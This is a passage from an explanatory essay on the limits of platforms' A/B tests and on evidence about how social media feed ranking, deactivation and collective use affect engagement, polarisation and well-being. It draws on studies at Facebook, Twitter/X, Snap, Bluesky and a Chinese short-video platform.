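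The figure of 2.4 minutes may be too high, because picking the top 1 per cent of noisy estimates, like picking winning experiments, favours overestimates. But if the pattern is right, a platform can use it to increase engagement. Mummalaneni and colleagues calculate that one extra response for each of the 48,716 most responsive users would add about 115,000 minutes of use, nearly four times as much as one for each of a similar number of the most active users. They suggest making responsive users' posts more prominent.

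This has limits. If Twitter boosted everybody equally, the order of posts would stay the same, and boosting some people may take attention away from others. Readers may also see posts they like less. The experiment measured only activity on Twitter, so we can't tell from it whether the people who came back were glad they did.

### The emotional contagion experiment

Most platform tests attract no public attention. The main exception was a Facebook experiment that Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published in June 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed the feeds of 689,003 people. Some saw fewer of their friends' posts containing positive words, and others saw fewer containing negative words. Each group had a control group whose feeds omitted posts at random.

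People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. Those who saw fewer negative posts shifted the other way. The main effects were about 0.02 standard deviations. By the formula above, 40,000 people per group would be enough to detect an effect that small, so Facebook could easily find a change that no individual would notice. The researchers argued that tiny effects could still matter across so many users. But they had only counted words, and people whose friends sound glum may write less cheerfully without feeling any worse themselves.

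The dispute was mostly about consent. Facebook had not told the participants or given them a way to opt out. The paper argued that they had consented by accepting Facebook's data use policy when they joined. Forbes then reported that the policy had not mentioned research at the time of the experiment, and that Facebook added the word four months later. Cornell University, where two of the authors had worked, had decided that its ethics board did not need to review the study because Facebook had collected the data. The journal published an expression of concern, saying that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules on human research, but that its practices might not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the right to opt out.

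Defenders of the study, including the bioethicist Michelle Meyer, replied that Facebook's ranking already altered the emotional tone of everybody's feed, and that people were objecting to the one case in which the company had tried to learn the effect. This is a good point about risk, since the experiment was probably no riskier than an ordinary ranking change. It is weaker on consent, because it could equally mean that Facebook should have asked for consent to the ordinary changes too. Kramer, who worked at Facebook, said the company had wanted to know whether friends' happy posts made people feel left out, and had worried that negative posts might lead people to avoid Facebook.

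## What a platform's own tests miss

Facebook's emotional contagion experiment could not have detected an effect that took a year to develop, or a change in how people behaved offline. It may also have understated the effect it was designed to measure. If moods spread between friends, some people in the control groups would have caught them from friends in the treated groups, which would have reduced the difference between the groups. Ordinary product tests have the same weaknesses. Companies can reduce most of them, but only with tests that cost more and rest on extra assumptions.

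### Effects slower than the test

Facebook once tested a filter that let through only relevant notifications. Sigerson and colleagues report that people with the filter at first spent less time on Facebook than people without it, but more after a year. A team that ended the test after two weeks would have seen only the decrease and probably dropped the filter. One possible explanation is that people open notifications more readily once most of them are worth opening.

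YouTube saw a similar result when it lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a holdout, a group of users from whom a company withholds a change for a long time to measure its lasting effect. Facebook removed some of the quality measures, including one against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. These users were more active by most metrics after a month, but less active after two years.

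Such reversals seem to be unusual. At a workshop held by Sigerson and colleagues, most of the experts from 15 platforms did not consider them a common problem, and thought that published examples exaggerate their frequency because surprising results are more interesting. In 200 tests at Netflix, launch decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95 per cent of the time. Researchers at Microsoft found no test in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. These findings are reassuring about effects that appear within a couple of months, but they are much weaker evidence about effects that take a year or two, because companies run few tests that long.

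Over time, the size of an effect changes more often than its direction. On social media, a change to the ranking can take about a month to reach half its eventual effect on daily users. If the remaining gap shrinks by the same proportion each week, a two-week test will measure only about 29 per cent of the eventual effect (1 − 0.5^½ ≈ 0.29). Effects can also fade. A badge that Pinterest tested raised daily users by 7 per cent soon after the test began, but by only 2.5 per cent in the long run.

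A slow effect should appear as a difference between the groups that is still changing when the test ends, but teams can't simply assume the change will continue. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) describes a seven-week test at WeChat Search, the search service in the Chinese messaging app, in which the number of days people searched rose steeply for two weeks and then levelled off slightly lower. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) analyses a Microsoft test with about 300,000 users per group, in which page views fell significantly in the first week, but the effect had gone by the end of the third.

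### Predicting the long run from the short run

Companies that can't wait for long-run results often use surrogate measures, short-run signals that predict a long-run outcome. Suppose a company finds that 30 per cent of past users who didn't open the app in a given week were still using it six months later, and that the share rises by 8 percentage points for each day that users opened it that week. If a new badge raises the average from 4 days a week to 4.1, the company can predict that the share still using the app in six months will rise from 62 to 62.8 per cent.

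*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out two assumptions behind this method. Surrogacy means that, once the company knows a person's short-run signals, knowing which version they had would not help it predict the long-run outcome. Comparability means that the link between signals and outcome is the same in the new test as in the data the company learned it from.

Surrogacy fails in the example if the badge irritates people. Suppose that, among people who open the app on the same number of days, those with the badge are 2 points less likely to stay. The true effect is then a fall of 1.2 points, although the company predicted a rise. Surrogacy can also fail because people who frequently open an app tend to have more free time, which a badge does not give them. Comparability fails if, for example, a rival app has appeared since the company collected its data and people now leave more easily.

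These failures happen in practice. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, a music service, in which methods that relied on observational data often misjudged the long-run effect and sometimes got its direction wrong. Netflix did better in its 200 tests, but *PROXIMA* (2026) reports that the early predictions had a precision of 79 per cent for launch decisions, so about a fifth of the launches they favoured would have been mistakes. If the 95 per cent agreement covers the same decisions, the predictions favoured at most about a quarter of the changes, and most of the agreement was about what not to launch.

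### A sleep reminder that raised late-night use

The software that ranks a feed learns from what people watch, so it also changes during a test. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign in which this may have mattered. One of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record friendly clips, mostly under 30 seconds, telling viewers it was late and time to sleep.

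The platform randomly assigned 10 per cent of its users to the campaign, which ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. If one of them opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranking software raised the scores of the sleep clips until one appeared in that person's feed. The boost then stopped, so it showed each user at most one clip. The researchers analysed 100,000 users from the campaign group and a control group of 100,000 other users. About 18 per cent of the campaign group received a clip, compared with 2 per cent of the control group.

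During the campaign, use between 1 and 5 a.m. was 14.75 per cent higher in the campaign group than in the control group. Total use was 2.18 per cent higher, or a little over two minutes a day for someone who spends the typical 1.8 hours on the platform. Late-night use was still 6.9 per cent higher in the first week after the campaign and 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth. Total use stayed 0.8 to 1.0 per cent higher for six weeks, after which the researchers could no longer distinguish the difference from zero. The late-night result is more reliable, because the weekly differences in total use were only about twice their standard errors.

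Luo and colleagues think the campaign retrained the recommender. If the recommender underestimates how much someone likes celebrity videos, it rarely shows them any, so it collects little evidence that its estimate is wrong. The campaign put a celebrity in the feed, people watched, and their viewing gave the recommender evidence for recommending more videos of related kinds.

Several results fit this account. The campaign group's feeds shifted towards categories that celebrity fans tended to see, such as games and anime, and the shift lasted for eight weeks after the boost ended. Viewing of live streams, which the boosted recommender did not select, hardly changed. The researchers also considered whether the clips had simply advertised celebrities. People became more likely to watch what the app recommended, but this increase was spread across almost all categories rather than concentrated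 in those close to celebrity content.

However, the researchers inferred the retraining from people's feeds and did not observe it directly. The clips may instead have kept some people up until late-night use became a habit. Those people would then have watched more of what people usually watch late at night, and the recommender would have shown them more of it. To distinguish between the two explanations, the platform could repeat the campaign and exclude the campaign week from the recommender's training data for half of the treated users. If late-night use stayed high only in the other half, retraining would be the better explanation. A repeat would also be useful because the effect is surprisingly large. Luo and colleagues estimate that receiving a clip raised a person's late-night use by 93 per cent during the campaign, although the boost affected at most one of about 400 videos in a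 day's feed.

The campaign may have affected the control group too. The platform trains its recommender on every user's viewing, so what treated users watched could have changed the feeds of untreated users. Luo and colleagues expect that this made their estimates too low, but probably not by much, since only a tenth of users were in the campaign.

### When one user's gain is another's loss

Interference occurs when one user's version of a product affects the outcomes of users who have another version. It can make a useless change look excellent. Suppose 200 men on a dating app are competing for dates with the same women, and they get 40 dates a week between them. The company splits the men into two groups of 100, each of which would normally get 20 dates, and shows one group's profiles more prominently. That group gets 28 dates and the other gets 12, so the total is still 40.

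The test shows a gain of 133 per cent, because 28 is two and a third times 12. But there are still 40 dates in total, so the boost only moved dates from one group to the other. If the company launches the boost for all 200 men, no profile is more prominent than another, and each group goes back to 20 dates.

The company won't find the mistake by repeating the test on a different share of users. If dates go to men in proportion to how prominent their profiles are, the results look like this:

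| Share of men boosted | Dates per 100 boosted men | Dates per 100 other men | Gain in the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 41.2 | 17.6 | 133% |
| 50% | 28.0 | 12.0 | 133% |
| 90% | 21.2 | 9.1 | 133% |
| 100% | 20.0 | – | – |

The last column never changes, so the finding would look very reliable. But the third column shows interference between the two groups, because men without the boost get fewer dates as more of their rivals receive it. This could not happen if the groups were independent. A company could therefore look for interference by boosting different shares of users in different places and comparing the users it did not boost. The same problem arose on a real dating platform, where *So, Who Likes You?* corrected for contacts that treated and untreated users shared.

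Interference can also hide an effect. If a new button leads people to send more messages, their friends in the control group will receive more messages and send more replies. Messaging then rises in both groups, so the difference between them understates the button's effect.

One remedy is cluster randomisation, in which a company assigns whole communities instead of individuals. The company could boost every man in half of its cities and nobody in the others. If men compete only with others in the same city, both sets of cities will have 20 dates per 100 men, and the test will correctly show no gain. The evaluation of malaria adverts in India used this approach, with whole districts as the clusters.

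Cluster randomisation assumes that users in one cluster have little effect on users in another. This holds fairly well for dating in distant cities, but not for two towns on the same commuter line, and hardly at all for videos that people watch all over a country. Randomising by cluster also makes tests much less precise, because people in the same city resemble each other and share the same weather, holidays and local news. With *m* users in each city and a share *ρ* of the variation lying between cities, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. If *m* is 100,000 and *ρ* is only 0.001, that factor is about 101, so each city provides about as much information as 1,000 people assigned individually. Such a test is unlikely to detect a gain of 0.1 per cent.

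### When everyone has the change

Some effects appear only when nearly everyone has the new version. If Facebook had tested its 2018 formula on 1 per cent of users, publishers and political parties would have had almost no reason to change what they posted, but they had a strong reason once the formula applied to everybody. The original test would not detect such an effect. It would appear later, as a change in what people post, and would also affect users who still had the old formula.

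For the same reason, even a long-lasting holdout can give the wrong answer. In the earlier example, many small launches cut a couple's conversation from 60 minutes a day to 54. If each partner's phone causes half of the loss and the company has held out 1 per cent of users, nearly all of those users' partners have the new version, so the held-out users talk for 57 minutes. The company compares 57 with 54 and finds a loss of three minutes when the real loss is six. A holdout assumes that the people in it live as they would if nobody had the change, which is doubtful for anything people do together, including using an app because their friends do.

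Platforms face a related problem when they test changes that affect creators, the people who make the posts and videos. If a company boosts half of its creators, those creators take views from the other half, just as the boosted men took dates. The usual solution is to split the viewers as well, so that treated viewers see only treated creators and control viewers see only control creators. The two groups of creators then can't compete for views, but everyone has less to watch.

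In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), who work at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, measured the losses this causes. They ran a test with no treatment on a large content platform, so every group had the same ranking policy. One group, with 10 per cent of viewers, could see new posts from 70 per cent of creators. A second group of the same size could see new posts from only 10 per cent of creators, and a third, with 2 per cent of viewers, could see them from only 2 per cent. The test ran for two months. The table compares the second and third groups with the first during one week near the end.

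| Engagement with new posts | 10% of creators | 2% of creators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Views | −1.2% | −7.6% |
| View time | −12.3% | −29.8% |
| Views of ten seconds or more | −16.7% | −38.5% |
| Posts viewed to the end | −19.0% | −41.8% |

When people could see new posts from only 10 per cent of creators, they opened almost as many of them but lost interest sooner. Engagement with established posts, which the test did not restrict, rose by about half a per cent. The effect on the whole feed was roughly a tenth the size of the effect on new posts. However, companies usually run these tests to study new posts.

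It may seem odd that a platform with a vast stock of posts should suffer from dividing it. Shen and colleagues explain this with a model in which the feed picks the best match for each viewer from a pool of candidates. If very good matches are rare but can be much better than the merely good ones, keeping a fraction *p* of the pool lowers the quality of the best match by:

loss = 1 − *p*^(1/*α*)

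A smaller *α* means that exceptional matches are more common. The size of the platform does not appear in the formula, so a platform with a hundred times as many posts would lose just as much. Under other assumptions about the distribution of matches, the loss shrinks as the platform grows, though sometimes very slowly. The data were not sufficient to determine which assumption is right.

The formula was fairly accurate outside the test from which the researchers estimated *α*. When they hid a random 10 per cent of all posts from each viewer in a separate experiment, it predicted a 0.7 per cent fall in view time, and the measured fall was 1.2 per cent, give or take 0.7. It was less accurate for the group with 2 per cent of creators, predicting a fall of 21 per cent when the actual fall was 30 per cent.

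In a real two-sided test, both groups would have the smaller pool, so most of the loss would cancel out when the company compared them. But the company would be testing its change on a platform with worse posts than its own, and the effect might differ on the full platform. By the formula, each group would need 47 per cent of viewers and creators to keep the loss of view time to 5 per cent, so the company could run only one test at a time.

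Creators whose new posts could reach 10 per cent of viewers submitted 2.4 per cent fewer posts than those whose posts could reach 70 per cent. This supports the idea that creators respond to how much attention they get, and suggests that a short test on viewers would miss some of the ways creators would respond to a full launch.

### Outcomes that nobody records

Luo and colleagues measured how long people used the app between 1 and 5 a.m., but not how long they slept, so the extra viewing may have replaced sleep or just time on a rival app. The company would count the campaign as a success if it judged by engagement alone.

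Better test designs can't detect effects on outcomes that a company doesn't record. If a company keeps a holdout for five years but records only clicks, it can learn only about the long-term effect on clicks. Surrogates don't help either, because a company can't learn which signals predict sleep until it has measured some people's sleep. Effects on unrecorded outcomes could appear only in sources outside the app, such as surveys, medical records or birth registers.

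Researchers can use an existing holdout to ask the people in it new questions. Facebook kept a random group of users free of adverts in their feeds for years. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) used this group to test whether adverts made Facebook less valuable to its users. Collis says in slides on the study that the team had stumbled upon an ideal experiment that was already running. They ran a deactivation experiment, in which researchers pay people to stop using a platform for a time, and gave participants a reason to state honestly how much money they would want. Among 53,083 users, those who saw adverts and those who didn't showed no significant difference in how much they valued Facebook.

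That result concerns adverts, not the features companies launch to raise engagement. The same approach could work for those features, but only if a company had withheld them from some users for long enough. For an outcome that involves two people, the company would also have to withhold the features from whole communities. To learn whether its launches had affected births, it might have to keep entire cities on an old version for several years and then ask residents whether they had children in that time.

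## Measuring effects on feeds, well-being and time with others

Outside researchers can change the order of people's feeds, pay people to leave a platform, or study what happened when a platform arrived somewhere, but they can't keep a city on an old version of Facebook for five years. These studies address different questions, and people often cite the result of one as an answer to another.

Suppose a student spends an hour a day on Instagram. If her feed showed the newest posts first, instead of those she seemed most likely to respond to, she might use it for 50 minutes. If she deleted the app, she would get the whole hour back but miss the party invitations that her friends still posted there. If everyone at her university deleted it, her friends would send the invitations some other way. The platform could therefore make her unhappy even if the ranking does her no harm. She might also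 be lonelier if only she left, even if she would prefer that nobody had joined.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological feed of the latest tweets from the accounts a person follows. In 2023 Twitter's software ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. That February the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked feed. The researchers also collected the first ten tweets in each person's chronological feed. Participants then rated both sets of tweets, mixed in random order.

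Of the political tweets the software picked, 62 per cent expressed anger and 46 per cent expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 52 and 38 per cent of those in the chronological feed. The ranked tweets also left readers feeling worse about their political opponents by 0.17 standard deviations, enough to move somebody from the middle of a group to about its 57th percentile. People reported more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness after reading the ranked tweets. The researchers had expected more happiness but less anger, since Twitter wanted people to come back.

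The audit also asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. This measured their stated preferences rather than those suggested by their clicks. They rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, and the ranked political tweets 0.18 lower.

The ranking had a much larger effect on use. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, describe a holdout of 1 per cent of accounts that Twitter had kept without the ranked feed since June 2016. El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2026) report in *Bonsai* that in November 2021 this group saw about 38 per cent fewer tweets a day than users with the ranked feed, so ranking raised the number of tweets people saw by about 60 per cent. The audit suggests that users found tweets in the ranked feed barely more welcome than those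 in the unranked one, though it studied different people in a later year.

Some of the dislike of political tweets probably reflects who wrote them. Opponents wrote 16 per cent of the political tweets in the ranked feed and 11 per cent of those in the chronological one, the opposite of what a "filter bubble" would produce. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets by stated preference, hostility fell mainly because tweets from opponents dropped out. The audit recorded reactions just after people read each tweet, so it can't show whether anybody stayed angry.

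### The Facebook and Instagram trials of 2020

To find lasting effects, researchers have to change people's feeds for longer. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) did this with Meta's help for three months around the 2020 US election. They gave chronological feeds to randomly chosen volunteers and left the others with the usual ranking. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

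People with chronological feeds spent less time on the platforms than people with ranked feeds. University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that participants with the ranked feed spent 73 per cent more time than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37 per cent more. The chronological group therefore spent about 21 per cent less time than the ranked group (1.37 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 0.79). El Malki and colleagues put the reductions at 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram.

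Some of this time went to other apps. Joshua Tucker, who helped lead the project, told Marketplace's *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers* that Facebook users with chronological feeds used Instagram more, and that Instagram users turned to TikTok. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* gives increases of 2.19 hours on TikTok and 5.63 hours on YouTube over the trial, or about five minutes a day combined. If a company makes its feed less engaging, people may therefore spend the time on a competitor's feed instead of with their families.

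The chronological feed also changed what people saw, and not always for the better:

| Type of content | Average share of Facebook feeds | Change on Facebook | Average share of Instagram feeds | Change on Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

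None of this significantly changed political knowledge or affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Two companion trials on Facebook also found no significant effect on polarisation. One removed reshared posts and, according to the University of Texas at Austin, left participants knowing less about the news. The other, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 people and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes.

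The samples were large enough to detect small effects, so these results are informative. Cunningham (2023) notes that all three trials found effects on polarisation below 0.03 standard deviations, measured after about six weeks on average. But an effect of 0.03 every six weeks would add up to about a quarter of a standard deviation in a year if it kept accumulating. It might equally fade, and a three-month trial is too short to show which. The trials also changed the feeds of only a small share of users, so publishers and politicians had no reason to change what they posted.

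### Did Meta's emergency measures spoil the baseline?

During the trial, Facebook changed the ranking that the researchers were using for comparison. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta introduced 63 "break-glass" changes around the election, which the published study did not report. In a separate Meta dataset, they found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent after the election.

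Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 41 per cent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes lowered the ranked feed's share by 24 per cent throughout the trial and did not affect the chronological feed, the gap without them would have been about 22 per cent (0.59 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 0.78).

This figure is rough because the trial began in September, several weeks before the drop that Bagchi and colleagues measured, and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Little is public about the 63 changes. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of them from a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write. For example, Facebook demoted posts that matched keywords about voter fraud, but stopped on 30 November, more than three weeks before the trial ended.

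The criticism seriously weakens the claim that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation. It weakens the finding about time much less, because measures against election lies are unlikely to explain why people spent a fifth less time on a chronological feed. The findings on attitudes fall somewhere in between. If the usual ranking is more divisive than the emergency version, the trial may have understated the effect of removing the usual ranking, but nobody knows by how much. The researchers stand by their results. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* argues that the undisclosed changes raise fundamental questions about the reliability of data from such collaborations.

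The problem can recur whenever a company controls the baseline. Rizoiu (2026), in *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare*, objects that a newer study also started from a feed Meta had already cleaned up, and that it tested a small change for a short time.

### Turning X's ranking on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report an experiment they ran on X (formerly Twitter) without working with the company. In 2023 X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so the researchers paid people to stay on a randomly assigned one for seven weeks. Because the 4,965 Americans who finished included people who had previously used each setting, the researchers could test the effects of switching the ranking on and switching it off separately.

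Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12. Among those who had been using the ranked feed, switching it off had no significant effect on engagement or these views. Affective polarisation did not change in either group.

The difference probably arises because people start following accounts the ranking shows them. X's ranking promoted political activists and demoted news organisations, and people who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists. Those activists would still be in their feed if they later switched to a chronological one. Most participants in the 2020 trials had already used ranked feeds for years, so removing the ranking for three months could not show how it had already affected them.

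The political findings warrant caution because the half of the experiment that produced them included only about 1,200 people, who had already chosen the chronological feed and so may differ from other users. The ranked feed also included posts from accounts they didn't follow. A conservative tilt may reflect the preferences of the platform's owner or the behaviour of X's users as much as a formula that rewards engagement.

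The study also measured self-reported well-being and found no significant effect. Based on the published estimates, the 95 per cent range for the effect of switching the ranking off runs from about 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.03 better, so a large benefit is unlikely. The estimate for switching it on is less precise and is consistent with a harm of up to about 0.10 standard deviations.

Researchers can isolate the effect of ranking by engagement more easily when they write the formula themselves. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a trial with 2,000 users of Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders build feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 US election, some participants had a feed that ranked posts by predicted engagement and others had a chronological one. The engagement feed contained about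 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content before the election and nearly 80 per cent more after it, according to Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Detox for Social Media*. The engagement feed also made people worse at judging what was normal in political discussion.

This is the clearest evidence that an engagement objective by itself makes a feed angrier. Lasting changes in attitude are harder to detect. In the review file of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), referees who saw an earlier plan for the trial doubted that it would have enough participants. By the sample-size formula for A/B tests, detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations takes about 18,000 people per group if researchers survey each person once. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*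 (2024) reports that attitudes can shift within days when researchers single out hostile posts. A switch to a chronological feed, however, changes many other things at once.

### Paying people to leave

People who deactivate their accounts for an experiment lose access to the ranked feed and to their messages, groups, event invitations and family photos. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the platform as a whole.

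In the best-known example, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid American users to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections, which freed about 60 minutes a day for the average person. Participants also spent less time on other social media, and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They reported these changes relative to what was usual for them, so we can't say how many of the 60 minutes went to other people and how many to television.

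An index of well-being, which included happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression, rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. People also knew less about the news and held less polarised views. When the payments ended, they went back to Facebook but used it about a fifth less than the control group did. The title of a later study of the same type, *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, matches the results on both knowledge and well-being.

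People who quit the platform in 2018 spent the freed time offline, but those given a duller feed in the 2020 trials spent some of it on other apps. One possible reason is that quitting disrupts the habit of picking up the phone, while a duller feed leaves it intact. Another is that the 2020 trials took place during the pandemic, when people had fewer opportunities to meet.

Many of the same researchers ran a much larger experiment before the 2020 election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The treated group deactivated their accounts for six weeks and the control group for only the first week, so the experiment measured the effect of five additional weeks. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) found effects on polarisation close to zero, unlike in 2018. It also found a possible fall in support for Donald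 Trump among people who left Facebook, but this did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

A 2025 working paper from the same experiment, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, reports that an index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for people who left Facebook and by 0.041 for those who left Instagram. Exploratory analysis suggested that the Facebook effect came from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25. (Meta also ran a deactivation study of its own, which it did not publish.)

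Leaving Facebook seems to make the average adult slightly happier, by between 0.06 and 0.09 standard deviations. In the X trial, people who stayed on the platform but stopped seeing a ranked feed showed no such gain. The comparison is loose because the studies covered different platforms in different years, but it does not support the idea that the order of posts causes most of the harm to well-being.

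### How much use people would rather avoid

Kleinberg and colleagues' model divided use into the part people want on reflection and the part they fall into on impulse, but it did not estimate either. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) come closest to doing so in *Digital Addiction*. They tracked about 2,000 Americans' use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones.

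For three weeks, some participants received about $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less, a 39 per cent reduction. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less, which suggests that using the apps now makes people more likely to use them later.

Other participants received a tool that let them set daily limits for their future use. Many people used it, though someone who always did what they had planned would have no reason to. On average, the tool cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks.

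The researchers fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that lack of self-control causes 31 per cent of use. If people could stick to their plans, they would use the apps about a third less. The estimate is higher than the 16 per cent because people could change or ignore the limits they set with the tool. It also depends more heavily on assumptions.

Either number is large enough to matter for anyone who treats time spent as a sign of satisfaction. However, the study did not compare apps designed for engagement with apps designed for something else, so it does not show whether designing for engagement caused the overuse. People also consume more than they intend of products that were never A/B tested, such as some biscuits.

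### When everybody leaves

All the deactivation experiments so far paid individuals to leave while most of their friends stayed. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 1,000 American college students about leaving as a group as well as individually, with real money potentially at stake. Students first said how much they would need to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while others kept it. They then said how much they would pay, or need to be paid, for everyone at their university, including themselves, to give it up.

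On average, students wanted $59 to give up TikTok alone, but would pay $28 for everyone to leave. For Instagram the figures were $47 and $10. These answers are consistent if being the only person without the app is worse than a world where nobody has it. Setting the value of that world to zero gives:

| Who has the app for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | $0 | $0 |
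| Everybody | −$28 | −$10 |
| Everybody except you | −$87 | −$57 |

Each student is better off joining than staying out, so students join, even though the average student would prefer that nobody did. The researchers call this a collective trap. Students without an account would pay an average of $67 for others to leave TikTok and $39 for them to leave Instagram, so the platforms also seem to make people who don't use them worse off.

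In an ordinary deactivation experiment, someone who demands $59 to leave TikTok may be getting $59 of entertainment from it, or may be avoiding exclusion that TikTok itself created. The payment doesn't distinguish these two cases, and neither does time spent, because both kinds of user open the app every day.

The dollar amounts deserve some scepticism. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, which could inflate the first figure relative to the second, but would not explain why the average student would pay anything to be rid of an app they use. Some students may also have been expressing disapproval of TikTok, or found it hard to imagine their whole university without it.

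In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin studied a real case in which whole student bodies joined a platform. Facebook opened at Harvard in 2004 and spread from college to college over about two and a half years. The researchers combined its arrival dates at 775 colleges with a long-running survey of student health.

The study used difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an exposed group with the change in a less exposed group. Suppose the share of students reporting depression rises from 20 to 24 per cent at colleges that have just got Facebook, and from 18 to 20 per cent at colleges still waiting for it. The estimated effect is 2 percentage points, the rise of 4 minus the rise of 2. The two groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that their rates would have changed by the same amount without Facebook. That assumption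 could fail if, for example, depression was already rising faster at the selective colleges that got Facebook first.

The study found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which the researchers estimate is about 22 per cent of the effect of losing a job. The harm was larger among students who might compare themselves unfavourably with their peers, such as those living off campus. The researchers think social comparison was the main cause.

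Because the whole college got Facebook, the estimate of 0.085 includes effects on students who didn't join. It is almost the same as the 0.09 from 2018, which is the effect of one person leaving. Very large network-wide effects on well-being would probably have made the college estimate much larger, so this is some evidence against them, although the measures differ and Facebook changed enormously between the two periods.

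Facebook introduced its News Feed only in September 2006, so for almost all of this period there was no feed to rank. Students looked at each other's profiles on computers. If the estimate is right, a social network can harm people's mental health without ranking posts by predicted engagement.

### Small averages and the people behind them

Researchers disagree about whether effects of this size should worry anyone. Orben and Przybylski (2019) made an influential case that the effects are small. In *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use*, they analysed surveys of more than 350,000 young people in every way they considered defensible, because other researchers could get almost any result by choosing which questions to count. They found that technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being, a correlation of about 0.06, and noted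 that eating potatoes had a similar association with well-being.

Correlations may also exaggerate the effect, since unhappy people may turn to their phones. Experiments avoid this problem, and *Do Social Media Experiments Prove a Link With Mental Health?* (Ferguson, 2024) combined 27 of them and found an average effect indistinguishable from zero. Even the deactivation results above may be too high, because participants know they have left, many have heard that leaving is good for them, and that belief could easily shift their answers by 0.06 standard deviations. Some people do better with social media. When Beyens and colleagues (2020) surveyed 63 Dutch teenagers several times a day, 46 per cent tended to feel better after browsing it and 10 per cent tended to feel worse.

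I think this case rebuts the claim that social media badly harms the typical user. It is a weaker reason to stop worrying, partly because averages can hide serious harm to a minority. A mean effect of 0.06 could come from everyone feeling slightly worse, or from a tenth of users feeling worse by 0.6 while the rest feel no different. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2022) looked specifically at social media and girls' mental health and found correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. Orben and colleagues (2022) themselves found that heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later mainly at certain ages, around 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys. The large deactivation experiments included only adults, so they can't show what happens at those ages.

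Many of the experiments that found nothing were also too small or too short. With 100 people per group, a trial can reliably detect only effects of 0.4 standard deviations or more, several times the size of those found in the large trials. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch have argued that trials lasting a week or less mostly measure the discomfort of withdrawal, and that longer ones tend to show benefits. They regrouped the studies after seeing the results, which weakens their argument, but the six-week experiment in 2020 fits it.

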